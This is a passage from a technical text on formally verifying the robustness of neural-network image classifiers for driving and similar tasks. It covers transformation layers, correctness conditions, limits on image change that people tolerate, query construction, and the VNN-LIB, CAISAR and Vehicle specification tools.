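Mohapatra and colleagues handle continuous changes with a method called Semantify-NN, which makes T part of the network. They fix the test picture x, write T(x, c) as one or more layers whose only input is c, and feed their output into f. The verifier then analyzes a network that maps c to the label. For a change of brightness, the input is one number instead of thousands of pixels, and a simple range for c describes the search space exactly.

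The extra layers must consist of operations that the verifier supports, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose that a transformation changes contrast by k and brightness by b, so that a pixel x becomes z = (1 + k)·x + b. The result must stay between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs can enforce this:

new pixel = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

If z is negative, both terms are 0. If z is between 0 and 1, the first term is z and the second is 0. If z is greater than 1, the formula gives z − (z − 1) = 1.

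In the two-pixel example, the extra layer outputs 0.6 + b and 0.2 + b. A verifier that keeps these as expressions in b finds that they differ by exactly 0.4, but one that immediately converts them to separate ranges produces the false alarm again. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) reports that propagating bounds through image-to-image transformations often gives loose or uninformative results, so the benefit of adding the layers depends on how the verifier handles them.

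Mohapatra and colleagues compared the approach with pixel boxes on 200 random test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The table shows the average change for which they could prove that a fully connected CIFAR-10 network would not switch to that label. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, converted here to degrees, and the other two changes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Box, same width for all pixels | Box, own width for each pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers, range split into parts | Smallest failure found by grid search |
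|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.2° | 1.7° | 20.8° | 58.4° | 87.4° |
| Saturation | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The network is the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the description of the search space and the splitting. For lightness, the best proof comes within about 7% of the first known failure, which leaves little undecided. For hue, there is a wide gap with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

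Rotation needs far more splitting. For a network that reads German road signs, the provable angle averaged 0.04° without splitting. Cutting the range into half-degree intervals, and each interval into 100 parts, raised it to 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which grid search found failures. The gap stayed large for the CIFAR-10 networks, one of which was provable up to 14.8° and failed at 37.5°.

One reason is that certifying a set of pictures in a single pass also certifies every weighted average of those pictures, which Mohapatra and colleagues prove for verifiers of the kind they use. The average of a stroke leaning left and a stroke leaning right is a cross. If the range of rotation includes both strokes, a single pass can succeed only if the network gives the cross the same label as the stroke, and there is no reason to expect that it will. Cutting the range into small intervals removes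 the problem, because the average of two nearly identical pictures looks like both of them. Changing the brightness does not cause this problem as long as no pixel reaches its limit, because the average of two brightened pictures is itself a brightened picture.

The layers preserve soundness if they compute exactly the T that the team intended. Some changes have no exact version that a verifier can process. For example, the sensor manufacturer for the wildfire detector in *veriFIRE* (2026) supplied a formula for blur that did not suit the verifier, so the team trained a network to imitate it. This network takes two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target, and produces a 5 × 5 pixel patch, which goes into the detector. According to the paper, the difference between the network and the formula is negligible compared with sensor noise.

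That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but the search space now consists of the imitated patches, and the true ones lie just outside it. A team could prove an upper limit e on the error for all permitted parameters and then let each pixel of the patch also vary by up to e, so that the enlarged space contains every true patch. Measuring the error on sampled parameters would not be enough because, as with a grid, the error could be larger between the samples.

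*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with more realistic changes called homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign, distorts when the camera moves.

### A learned image generator

Imitating blur produces a small patch, but a network can also generate the entire picture. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) did this in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* for a component that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Their generator takes the distance d and the car's angle θ to the line and produces a 16 × 16 pixel black-and-white picture. They trained it on 10,000 pictures from a driving simulator.

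The formula then covers positions of the car instead of changes to a test picture: for every d and θ in a given range, the component's estimate for the generated picture is within 25 cm of d. The correct answer is already known because d is an input to the generator. Serrano and colleagues divided the range into 400 cells and ran a verifier on each. In 208 hours of computation, it proved the formula for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. A counterexample here is a distance and an angle, which is much more informative to an engineer than a list of pixel values.

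In a second experiment, they added a gap of variable width to the lane marking. They relaxed the tolerance to 50 cm and used a different network for the estimates, yet the verifier could verify only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

Serrano and colleagues describe their result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is the generator. In terms of the rule above, the set of generated pictures overlaps the set of real ones but does not contain it. The generator's copies of the simulator's pictures scored 0.823 on a similarity measure where identical pictures score 1, and the simulator's pictures are only copies of a road. The component and the generator learned from the same 10,000 pictures, so if a kind of picture is missing from them, the component is likely to fail on it and the generator is unlikely to produce it. The verifier could not find a failure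 on pictures the generator doesn't produce, even if it proved all 400 cells.

Later work faces the same difficulty. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a network-controlled aircraft taxiing, in which the team added a recall metric to evaluate how well the generator covers the plausible pictures. A high score makes a proof more relevant, but the score is still measured on samples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that a mismatch between the formula and reality is often unavoidable, and proposes that people check both the changes a generator produces and the resulting counterexamples.

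Verification speed has improved more than fidelity. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports checks that take less than a second on driving networks, using data whose brightness varied from 50% to 150% of the original in the widest setting. The brightness in the data varied at random, which does not cover every value in the range as a formula could.

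If the pictures come from a simulator, the simulator can replace the generator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose a formula over all the simulator's settings, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. Their demonstration uses 7 × 7 pictures with only black or white pixels, and a network trained on 500 of them to raise an alarm if any white pixel appears in the lower half. One solver took 434 seconds to prove that the network never misses such a pixel. Three other solvers ran out of time after an hour.

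Geometric methods can handle slightly larger scenes. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that divides the possible camera positions into regions, so that the camera records the same picture from every position within a region. This is similar to VeriVis, but applied to viewpoints. The method took about an hour on artificial scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. With an exact simulator or camera model, the proof covers everything the model can produce, but it remains uncertain whether the real world looks like the model.

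### A learned detector of the input condition

Some requirements concern a kind of scene that no transformation of a test item can define. Cheng and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi that uses camera images to suggest the next point and direction for the car to follow. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, although people can recognise such a bend when they see it.

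Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to recognise right-hand bends. This detector takes the values from one of the Audi network's last layers as input and outputs 1 if it detects such a bend and 0 otherwise. The formula covers the possible values in that layer. Whenever the detector outputs 1, the rest of the Audi network must not produce a far-left suggestion. The proof leaves out all the earlier layers, which makes a network with millions of neurons manageable.

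The formula still needs limits on the values in the chosen layer. Limits that provably hold for every possible picture can be too wide for a proof. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest values that occurred for the training images, which came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany under varying weather. These limits were too coarse as well, so in some cases the team also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring values. This helps in the two-pixel example because the separate ranges allow a score of 0.0, but the recorded difference would be 0.4 for every b.

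With these limits they proved the requirement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. Other conditions did not reach the proof stage. For example, a detector for vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network's last layers no longer contain information that it does not need for its output.

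The proof assumes that values in operation stay within the recorded limits. Training images cannot guarantee this, so the car needs a monitor that raises a warning whenever a value falls outside these limits. The proof also assumes that the detector recognises every right-hand bend. If the detector wrongly outputs 1 for a straight road, the search space is too large, and the worst result is a false alarm. If it outputs 0 for a real bend, the proof does not cover that image.

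Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that a picture shows the condition and the detector misses it. They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on the training images that the detector missed. This number can be misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose 1% of pictures show a sharp right-hand bend and the detector misses half of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof leaves out half of the bends. It is more useful to report the share of bends that the detector misses, which is 50% here.

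## Defining correct behaviour and how much change is allowed

If the frost in a picture is thick enough, nobody can see the car behind it, and it may no longer be reasonable to require the label "car". Developers therefore have to choose the correctness condition together with a limit on how much the pictures may change.

### Six kinds of correctness condition

In this table, x′ is short for the altered picture T(xᵢ, c), and yᵢ is the true answer for xᵢ.

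| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True label | f(x′) = yᵢ | Every frosted version of a photograph of a car gets the label "car". |
| Unchanged output | f(x′) = f(xᵢ) | Every frosted version gets the same label as the clear photograph, whatever that label is. |
| Tolerance | yᵢ − δ ≤ f(x′) ≤ yᵢ + δ | The reported distance to a pedestrian is within δ = 50 cm of the true distance. |
| Forbidden output | f(x′) is not in B | A robot close to an obstacle never chooses an action from B, the set of actions that lead to a collision. |
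| Relation between runs | R( f(x′), f(m(x′)) ) | If m mirrors a picture, the steering angle for the mirrored picture is the opposite of the first angle, to within 1°. |
| Graded by severity | f(x′) is in S₁, or at least in the larger set S₂ | The label for a stop sign is "stop", or at least either "stop" or "yield". |

A tolerance has to allow for errors in the test data. If the recorded distances can be wrong by up to 20 cm, the formula must require an output within 30 cm of the recorded distance to guarantee that it is within 50 cm of the true distance.

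Developers can specify a forbidden output without knowing the correct one, which helps when several outputs would be acceptable. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of a robot near an obstacle. But a robot that never moves also avoids every collision, so developers usually need a second condition that requires useful behaviour.

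A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs for related inputs must compare, like the one about mirrored pictures. It is also a k-safety property, which means that k runs of the component are enough to demonstrate any violation. Here k is 2, because the rule compares two steering angles. Engineers can check such a relation by placing two copies of f side by side and feeding both from the same c, so the verifier must handle a network twice the size. The "unchanged" condition also compares two outputs, but one copy is enough because f(xᵢ) is a fixed value that the developers can compute in advance.

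A metamorphic relation needs no labels either, but a useless component may satisfy it. For example, a component that always steers straight ahead passes the mirror test. The relation must also be true of the task. Where traffic keeps to the right, a mirrored picture shows the car on the wrong side of the road, and the opposite steering angle would keep it there.

### Violations graded by severity

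Most conditions treat all violations alike, although reading a stop sign as "yield" is less dangerous than reading it as "50 mph". Marzari and colleagues therefore let the analyst define several nested sets of acceptable outputs. The verifier looks for the strictest of these sets for which the formula holds.

Suppose a verifier finds that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3, the score for "yield" between 2 and 4, and every other score below 2. The network chooses the label with the highest score. The first two ranges overlap, so either label could be chosen. Since "yield" always scores at least 2, the network can't choose any label besides these two. The condition "stop or yield" therefore holds without further computation, although the strict condition is still undecided.

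Marzari and colleagues tried this on 50 verification problems with CIFAR-10 images. They allowed each pixel to change by one or two brightness levels out of 255 and stopped the verifier after 100 seconds.

| Change per pixel | Acceptable labels | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | Exact class only | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 level | Same category, such as mammals | 48 | 2 | 0 |
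| 1 level | Same broad group (animals or vehicles) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 levels | Exact class only | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 levels | Same category, such as mammals | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 levels | Same broad group (animals or vehicles) | 45 | 1 | 4 |

The network is the same in every row, so the higher counts come from weakening the condition. Whether the weaker condition is worth proving depends on the hazard. The categories in this experiment group horses with both mammals and land vehicles, which is fine for a demonstration but would make little sense on a road. Reading "stop" as "yield" is tolerable only if the rest of the car responds cautiously enough. Marzari and colleagues suggest slowing down and stopping at either sign, but this adds a requirement for the driving software, and someone has to show that the software meets it.

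They also applied the method to a simulated robot that follows a person. When the person walks towards it, the robot should back away quickly in a straight line, though backing away slowly while turning is tolerable. The robot stayed within the tolerable limits when the camera image had a bright patch or noise, but exceeded them and risked a collision when pixels were randomly blacked out. A yes-or-no check would have shown the same violation for all three disturbances.

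### When "unchanged" preserves a mistake

Many teams use the "unchanged" condition because it works without labels. Suppose f labels a clear photograph of a car "boat" and gives the same label for every permitted amount of frost. The formula is true and the verifier correctly reports "holds", but for this photograph the proof guarantees that the component is wrong throughout the region.

Hu and colleagues' small brightness illustration shows the same problem. ResNet50 labelled two of the six altered pictures correctly, but it kept its prediction from the original picture for five of them, so at least three of the preserved predictions were wrong.

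When labels are available, the team can establish the true-label condition by proving that the output is unchanged and checking that f labels the original correctly, because f(x′) = f(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ) = yᵢ imply f(x′) = yᵢ. The team should report the two results together. If a verifier proves unchanged output for 900 of 1,000 items, and f labels 850 of those 900 originals correctly, only the 850 support the requirement, and the other 50 are proven failures.

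### When the change alters the right answer

The true-label condition compares the output for the altered picture with the label of the original. The requirement is f(x′) = y(x′), where y(x) is the true answer for any picture x, but the formula contains f(x′) = y(xᵢ). The two conditions agree only if y(x′) = y(xᵢ) for every permitted c. The verifier cannot check this because nobody has a formula for y, so people have to establish it separately.

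Sometimes the new answer is easy to calculate. If T shifts a picture c pixels to the right, a pedestrian at column yᵢ moves to column yᵢ + c, and the output must be close to that value. If the correctness condition still used yᵢ, a detector that located the pedestrian correctly would fail it. In such cases the condition must depend on c as well as i.

The error can be harder to notice with labels. A search space that is too large produces false alarms, but these are a safeguard only if the correctness condition is also right for the extra pictures. If the condition requires the old label for a picture whose true label has changed, a component can satisfy the formula by giving the wrong label, and there will be no alarm to inspect.

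*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a network for handwritten digits. The network's developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, it gives the correct test label even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is large, because at 0.5 every picture could turn completely mid-grey. The regions around a "3" and a "5" would then contain the same grey picture, and no component could give it both labels.

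Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a test digit, finds the closest training picture of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and uses it to alter the original within the limit of 0.4. They ran it on 100 digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. They then asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half unaltered, and counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new digit.

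People's labels differed from the original test label for 37% of the program's 100 pictures and 88% of those altered by hand. The network still gave the original label for 96% of the program's pictures, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but the formula required the wrong label for many of the pictures it covered.

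A smaller limit reduces the problem but does not remove it. At 0.3, people changed their label for 21% of the program's pictures and 26% of the hand-altered ones. Training for robustness can make the problem worse. Among the program's pictures whose label had changed at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. A team that keeps retraining a component until such a formula holds may therefore be teaching it to ignore real differences between objects.

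Using a different distance measure does not solve this in general. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as random noise that hardly anyone would notice. An ideal measure would always place pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With it, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new picture, because the picture would be closest to the example that shares its label.

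Transformations that imitate real conditions are usually better than arbitrary changes to each pixel. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) classes common changes such as blur and noise as safe, since they preserve the true label even when they change the pixel values a great deal. That is reasonable for moderate amounts, but enough blur makes any car unrecognisable, so developers still need a limit for each transformation.

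### Measuring how much change people tolerate

Hu and colleagues set this limit with an experiment. They first needed a scale for the amount of change, since the same setting of c affects different pictures differently. Their measure of visual change, written Δᵥ, runs from 0 to 1 and combines two existing measures of image quality:

- Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered picture. A value of 1 means perfect quality, and a value above 1 means that the change improved the picture.
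- The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) estimates whether people can see the change at all. It is infinite if they can't.

Δᵥ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 − VIF otherwise. In the paper's illustrations, Δᵥ is 0.507 for a brightened picture of a car and 0.985 for a badly blurred one.

The measure suits noise, blur, and changes of light or colour, but Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that it does not suit geometric changes such as rotation. To set a limit for rotation, a team would have to find another measure or test people directly at different angles.

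About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison with a network fair, and chose "car" or "not car". A pattern of noise appeared between pictures. For each of the eight transformations, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs. Five people labelled each picture, giving 40,000 answers each for the altered and original pictures. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, and the team discarded answers from anyone who failed its qualification tests or sanity checks. A second experiment covered four of the transformations on CIFAR-10 images.

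To find the limits, they sorted the pairs by Δᵥ, divided the scale into equal intervals, and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals. The correctness limit is the value of Δᵥ at which accuracy drops. The consistency limit is the value at which answers for altered pictures start to differ from answers for their originals more often than they do in the 5% of pairs with the least visual change. Those pairs serve as the baseline because people are not perfectly consistent even when the change is that small. Nobody saw both versions of a picture, so the consistency limit reflects agreement between different people.

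Hu and colleagues do not make clear what counts as a drop in performance. They describe the limit as the point where performance falls "statistically significantly", but their printed rule selects the first interval where the probability of a drop is at least 5%. A 5% probability is much weaker evidence of a drop than statistical significance, so the printed rule would usually end the range earlier.

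The choice matters most for small experiments. Suppose people label 95% of the originals correctly. With 250 independent answers in an interval, a significance test detects a drop only if accuracy there falls below about 92.5%. With 50 answers, accuracy has to fall below 90%. A smaller experiment would therefore tend to give a wider range, which is less safe. The printed rule tends to give a narrower range, because fewer answers leave more doubt about whether accuracy has dropped. Anyone repeating the experiment should fix the rule and the number of answers per interval in advance.

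The table gives the largest tolerated Δᵥ. For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's table lists 0.87, but its text gives 0.8 and 0.86.

| Transformation | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB colour values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
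| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The limits differ so much between transformations that a single value for all of them would be far too strict for blur or far too generous for colour jitter. They also depend on the pictures. People tolerated less frost on CIFAR-10 images, which are small and already look blurry. Hu and colleagues accept that the limits apply only to pictures of the same kind, such as road scenes from the same area taken with similar cameras.

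To test whether the limits would apply to new images of the same kind, the researchers recalculated the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant difference from the full results. This is a fairly weak test because both subsets came from the original images, and testing on new ones would be more convincing.

A limit based on average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that people can recognise every picture within it. A patch of frost over a distant car changes little of the picture, so Δᵥ stays low, but it may hide the entire car. A formula that uses the average limit for every item would still require the label "car", and the resulting counterexample might be a picture that no driver could have labelled correctly either. Developers can avoid this by showing people heavily altered versions of each test item and lowering the limit for any item those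 people no longer recognise. They then have to convert the limit on Δᵥ into a limit on c before a verifier can use it.

### Checking 13 classifiers against the limits

Hu and colleagues used the limits to check 13 image classifiers, seven on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. The correctness requirement was the average-accuracy requirement described earlier, applied to pictures altered within the limit. Under the consistency requirement, a classifier had to keep its predictions on these pictures as often as on barely altered ones.

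No classifier met the requirements with 95% confidence. The largest drop in accuracy was for a CIFAR-10 network under changes of contrast, from 99.36% to 91.33%. The smallest was for an ImageNet network with added noise, from 99.70% to 99.59%. A few ImageNet networks kept their predictions slightly more often than required. Classifiers also ranked differently on the two requirements. For example, one CIFAR-10 network came second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression and last for consistency.

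These accuracies are high partly because the task has only two answers. If one picture in ten shows a car, a component that never reports a car is still 90% accurate. With the same mix of pictures, a drop of 0.45 percentage points could mean that the component misses another 4.5% of the cars.

The estimated drop in the ResNet50 noise check described earlier was of this size (0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061). To pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence range had to be zero or less:

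0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

The upper end of the range, 0.0145, is above zero, so the check did not show that ResNet50 meets the requirement. It did not show a violation either, because the lower end is 0.0045 − 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ −0.0055, so the range includes a drop of zero.

Because the standard deviation was 0.0061, ResNet50 would have had to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clear ones to pass. That was impossible, because it already labelled 99.53% of the clear pictures correctly. The failure therefore reveals little about ResNet50. Larger batches of pictures would narrow the range, but a component whose true drop was exactly zero would still pass only about one time in 20. It is more practical for the requirement to specify how much accuracy a component may lose. The same data would have been enough to show that ResNet50 loses at most 1.5 percentage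 points.

Even a clear pass would be weaker evidence than a proof of the formula, because the requirement concerns average accuracy and the check only samples the permitted changes. If the formula holds with the true-label condition, accuracy on the altered test items is 100%, which also meets the average requirement for those items.

### Later work on the same method

Shen and colleagues extended the experiment to 7,718 participants, 14 transformations and 16 object classes, again showing each image for 200 milliseconds. They measured people's accuracy over the whole scale from Δᵥ = 0 to Δᵥ = 1 instead of deriving a limit. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point that differed between transformations.

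In a comparison of people with 21 networks, no network matched human accuracy over the whole range of image changes. The gap was widest for blur. For frost, a standard ResNet50 scored about 52% on an index of human performance, where 100% means the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. Retraining on altered pictures raised its score to 69%.

Shen and colleagues also found that four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, as did five kinds of blur. A team could therefore measure human tolerance for one kind of noise and reuse the limit for the other three. However, most of the networks performed differently under Gaussian and uniform noise, so the component needs a separate proof for each kind of noise, even if the limit is the same.

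*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) adapts the requirements to object detection, where the output includes a box around the object as well as a label. It splits the task into locating objects and labelling them. Overall precision is the product of the two parts' precision, so it does not fall if neither part's precision falls.

The reverse need not be true. Suppose both parts start with a precision of 0.90, which gives 0.81 overall. If frost lowers the first to 0.85 and raises the second to 0.96, the overall precision is about 0.82. The detector then meets the overall requirement even though it locates objects less well. For emergency braking, developers may want to set a separate requirement for each part.

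A human study can also measure how plausible altered images look. For *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth, participants saw three strengths of the same alteration and chose the one that looked "reasonably" corrupted. Their choices matched the strengths used in the benchmark 87.14% of the time on average. This supports the plausibility of the images but does not establish that people could still do the task with them, so it would not be enough to set a human-tolerated range.

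### Where people also fail

In the digit experiment, altering the picture could change the true answer, but frost on a lens doesn't change it, because the car is still on the road however little of it the camera can see. Beyond the human-tolerated range, the true label is still "car" and there is still a danger of hitting it. The limit marks where it stops being reasonable to expect people to see the car, but it doesn't make a miss beyond that point acceptable.

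Developers therefore need another requirement for those pictures. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes that a network should aim for accuracy on good images but favour recall on poor ones, finding as many objects as possible even if it raises more false alarms. The paper also suggests switching from the camera to a laser scanner when visibility is poor. Within the human-tolerated range, the correctness condition could be "the label is car". Beyond that range, it could instead forbid a particular output, as in "the label is never empty road". In a system like SMIRK, however, more false alarms would cause more ghost braking.

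Human performance can also be too low a standard. The three best networks in the study by Shen and colleagues were more accurate than people when heavy Gaussian noise pushed Δᵥ above 0.85. If the hazard requires reliable detection in such conditions and a component can provide it, the requirement should demand it even though people would fail.

The experiment may underestimate people in other respects. Participants saw a still photograph for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can watch a moving scene for several seconds. With more time, people could probably recognise cars through more frost, so a component that met the requirement could still miss cars that an attentive driver would see. A team could repeat the experiment with short video clips, shown for as long as its own system has before it must act.

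Finally, the original method uses human data only to set how far the pictures may change. It bases the required accuracy on the component's own performance on unaltered pictures, so a component that misses a third of all cars in clear weather can pass if it misses no more than a third in frost. The tolerated number of misses has to be derived from the hazard instead, as in the earlier calculation for stopped vehicles.

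## Writing the formula and choosing a way to settle it

A verifier takes a network, a range for its inputs and a description of a failure, then searches the range for an input that causes the failure described. A mistake in any of the three can make a faulty component look safe.

### From a photograph to a query

Take a photograph xᵢ of a car, a classifier with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a transformation that brightens every pixel by the same amount c. The team builds the query in five steps:

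1. Fix the interval Cᵢ for this photograph, for example c from 0 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Compose everything that happens to the picture. T brightens it, the preprocessing p converts the pixels to the scale that the network expects, and f computes a score for each class. The result is a single function of c: gᵢ(c) = f( p( T(xᵢ, c) ) ). If the team writes T and p as extra layers, gᵢ is itself a network.
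3. Add the correctness condition. The label is "car" if the car score is higher than each of the other nine scores.
4. Negate the whole statement. The opposite of "for every c, all nine comparisons hold" is "for some c, at least one of them fails".
5. Give the negated statement to the verifier as a search for a counterexample.

With the name of each class standing for its score in gᵢ(c), the search is:

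there is a c from 0 to 0.2 for which aeroplane ≥ car, or bird ≥ car, or cat ≥ car, or deer ≥ car, or dog ≥ car, or frog ≥ car, or horse ≥ car, or ship ≥ car, or truck ≥ car

If no such c exists, every permitted version of the photograph gets the label "car". Because the formula uses ≥, a tie counts as a failure, which is the cautious choice.

Joining the nine alternatives with "and" instead of "or" is an easy mistake. The verifier then looks for a picture in which all nine other classes score at least as high as "car". A picture that scores 5 for "truck", 4 for "car" and 1 for everything else gets the wrong label but doesn't fit that description, so the verifier can report that no counterexample exists. For a forbidden label, "and" is correct. If the component must never answer "ship", a failure is a picture in which "ship" scores at least as high as all nine other classes. A tolerance gives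 only two alternatives, an output that is too low or one that is too high.

Preprocessing causes a different mistake. If p subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides the result by 0.25, brightening the picture by 0.2 raises the network's inputs by 0.8. A team that applies the range from 0 to 0.2 directly to the network's inputs covers brightening only up to 0.05, instead of the intended 0.2.

The complete formula covers n test items, and a team would normally run a separate query for each. The formula holds only if none of the queries has a counterexample. Separate queries show which items fail, whereas one large query could stop at the first failure.

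### Turning a visual-change limit into an interval

Step 1 assumes that the interval for c is known, but the human experiments by Hu and colleagues give a limit on visual change, such as Δᵥ = 0.84 for frost, rather than on c itself. A check that samples altered pictures can measure Δᵥ for each one and discard those beyond the limit.

Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant. Δᵥ compares two whole pictures using squares, ratios and logarithms, so the condition "Δᵥ is at most 0.84" can't go into their queries. The team therefore has to work out beforehand, for each photograph, which values of c keep Δᵥ within the limit.

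The largest permitted c is easy to find if Δᵥ never falls as c rises. For frost between 0 and 1, the team measures Δᵥ at c = 0.5. If it is within the limit, the largest permitted c is at least 0.5, and the next measurement is at 0.75. Otherwise, the next measurement is at 0.25. Ten measurements narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the range. Using the upper end of the remaining interval makes the search space slightly too large, so the worst result is a false alarm. For 1,000 photographs and eight transformations, the searches take 80,000 measurements. A change that works in both directions, such as darkening and brightening, needs a separate search for each direction.

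Programs that add frost or noise often choose a random pattern on each run, so the same c could give a different Δᵥ each time. The team must therefore fix the pattern for each photograph, and the proof then covers only that pattern.

Visual change doesn't always increase with c. Turning a picture's hue through a full circle restores the original colours, so Δᵥ must rise and then fall. Suppose that Δᵥ is within the limit for c up to 0.3 and again from 0.6 to 0.8. The halving method finds too much change at 0.5 and ends at 0.3. The formula then omits the values from 0.6 to 0.8, so a proof doesn't cover the whole requirement. If the second permitted range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, the change at 0.5 is within the limit and the method ends at 0.6. The interval then includes values between 0.3 and 0.4, where the change exceeds the limit, so a counterexample there may be a false alarm.

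An unsteady Δᵥ can therefore make the check unsound or incomplete, depending on where the measurements fall. Measuring Δᵥ at a few hundred values of c for each photograph will reveal most dips, and the team can then run one query for each permitted stretch. The measurements could still miss a very narrow stretch, so the team should record its assumption that Δᵥ grows steadily between the measured values. False alarms are easier to deal with because the team can measure Δᵥ for any counterexample the verifier reports.

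### The file formats

The verifier usually receives the query as an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file containing the network and a VNN-LIB file containing the input range and the description of a failure. VNN-LIB can express only searches for an input that satisfies some conditions, so users must negate each requirement themselves.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe several other weaknesses of the first version of VNN-LIB. It cannot treat a picture as a single object, so every pixel needs its own lines. In their example, a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The brightness query would need only about twenty, because gᵢ has one input. A file can refer to only one network, so comparing two networks, or two runs of the same one, requires special tools. The first version also has no formal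 definition, and neither does ONNX. The ONNX entry for convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, describes it in a single sentence.

Users have worked around these limits by adding layers to the network, though each added layer must also be checked. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, LinearizeNN, whose correctness condition depends on both the input and the output. Its developers added a connection that copies the input to the output, followed by a layer that combines the two. The same method would work for the shifted pedestrian in the previous section, whose correct column is yᵢ + c. An extra layer can subtract c from the reported column, so that the condition becomes an ordinary range around yᵢ. In a benchmark about electricity networks, the developers moved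 equations with sines and cosines into the neural network because VNN-LIB could not express them.

Version 2.0 removes many of these obstacles. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) gives the language a formal syntax, a type system and a precise meaning. It lists the minimum that any network format must provide, so the language doesn't depend on a particular version of ONNX. But it doesn't make ONNX itself precise, so the exact meaning of the network file still has to be defined elsewhere. According to Ladner and colleagues, the new version supports several networks and nonlinear operations. All 24 benchmarks in the main part of the 2026 competition were provided in both versions, and some tools used the old version when they couldn't read something in the new one.

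### CAISAR and Vehicle

A formula for 1,000 photographs must also include 1,000 sets of pixel values, which would be tedious to enter by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues compare two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which the user writes the property once and names the dataset it applies to. The software then reads the images and labels from that dataset.

CAISAR adds vectors, networks and datasets to WhyML, an existing language for program verification. It can translate a specification to VNN-LIB, so it works with most leading verifiers, but it can't include an input's dimensions in the input's type. Vehicle can, so it can reject a 32 × 32 picture for a network that takes 28 × 28 pictures before any verification starts. Vehicle also gives a separate verdict for each image and can pass a proved property to Agda, a tool for proofs about the surrounding program, but it works with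 far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and can't combine several of them. In either language, a team could supply the lower and upper limits of c as data alongside the labels.

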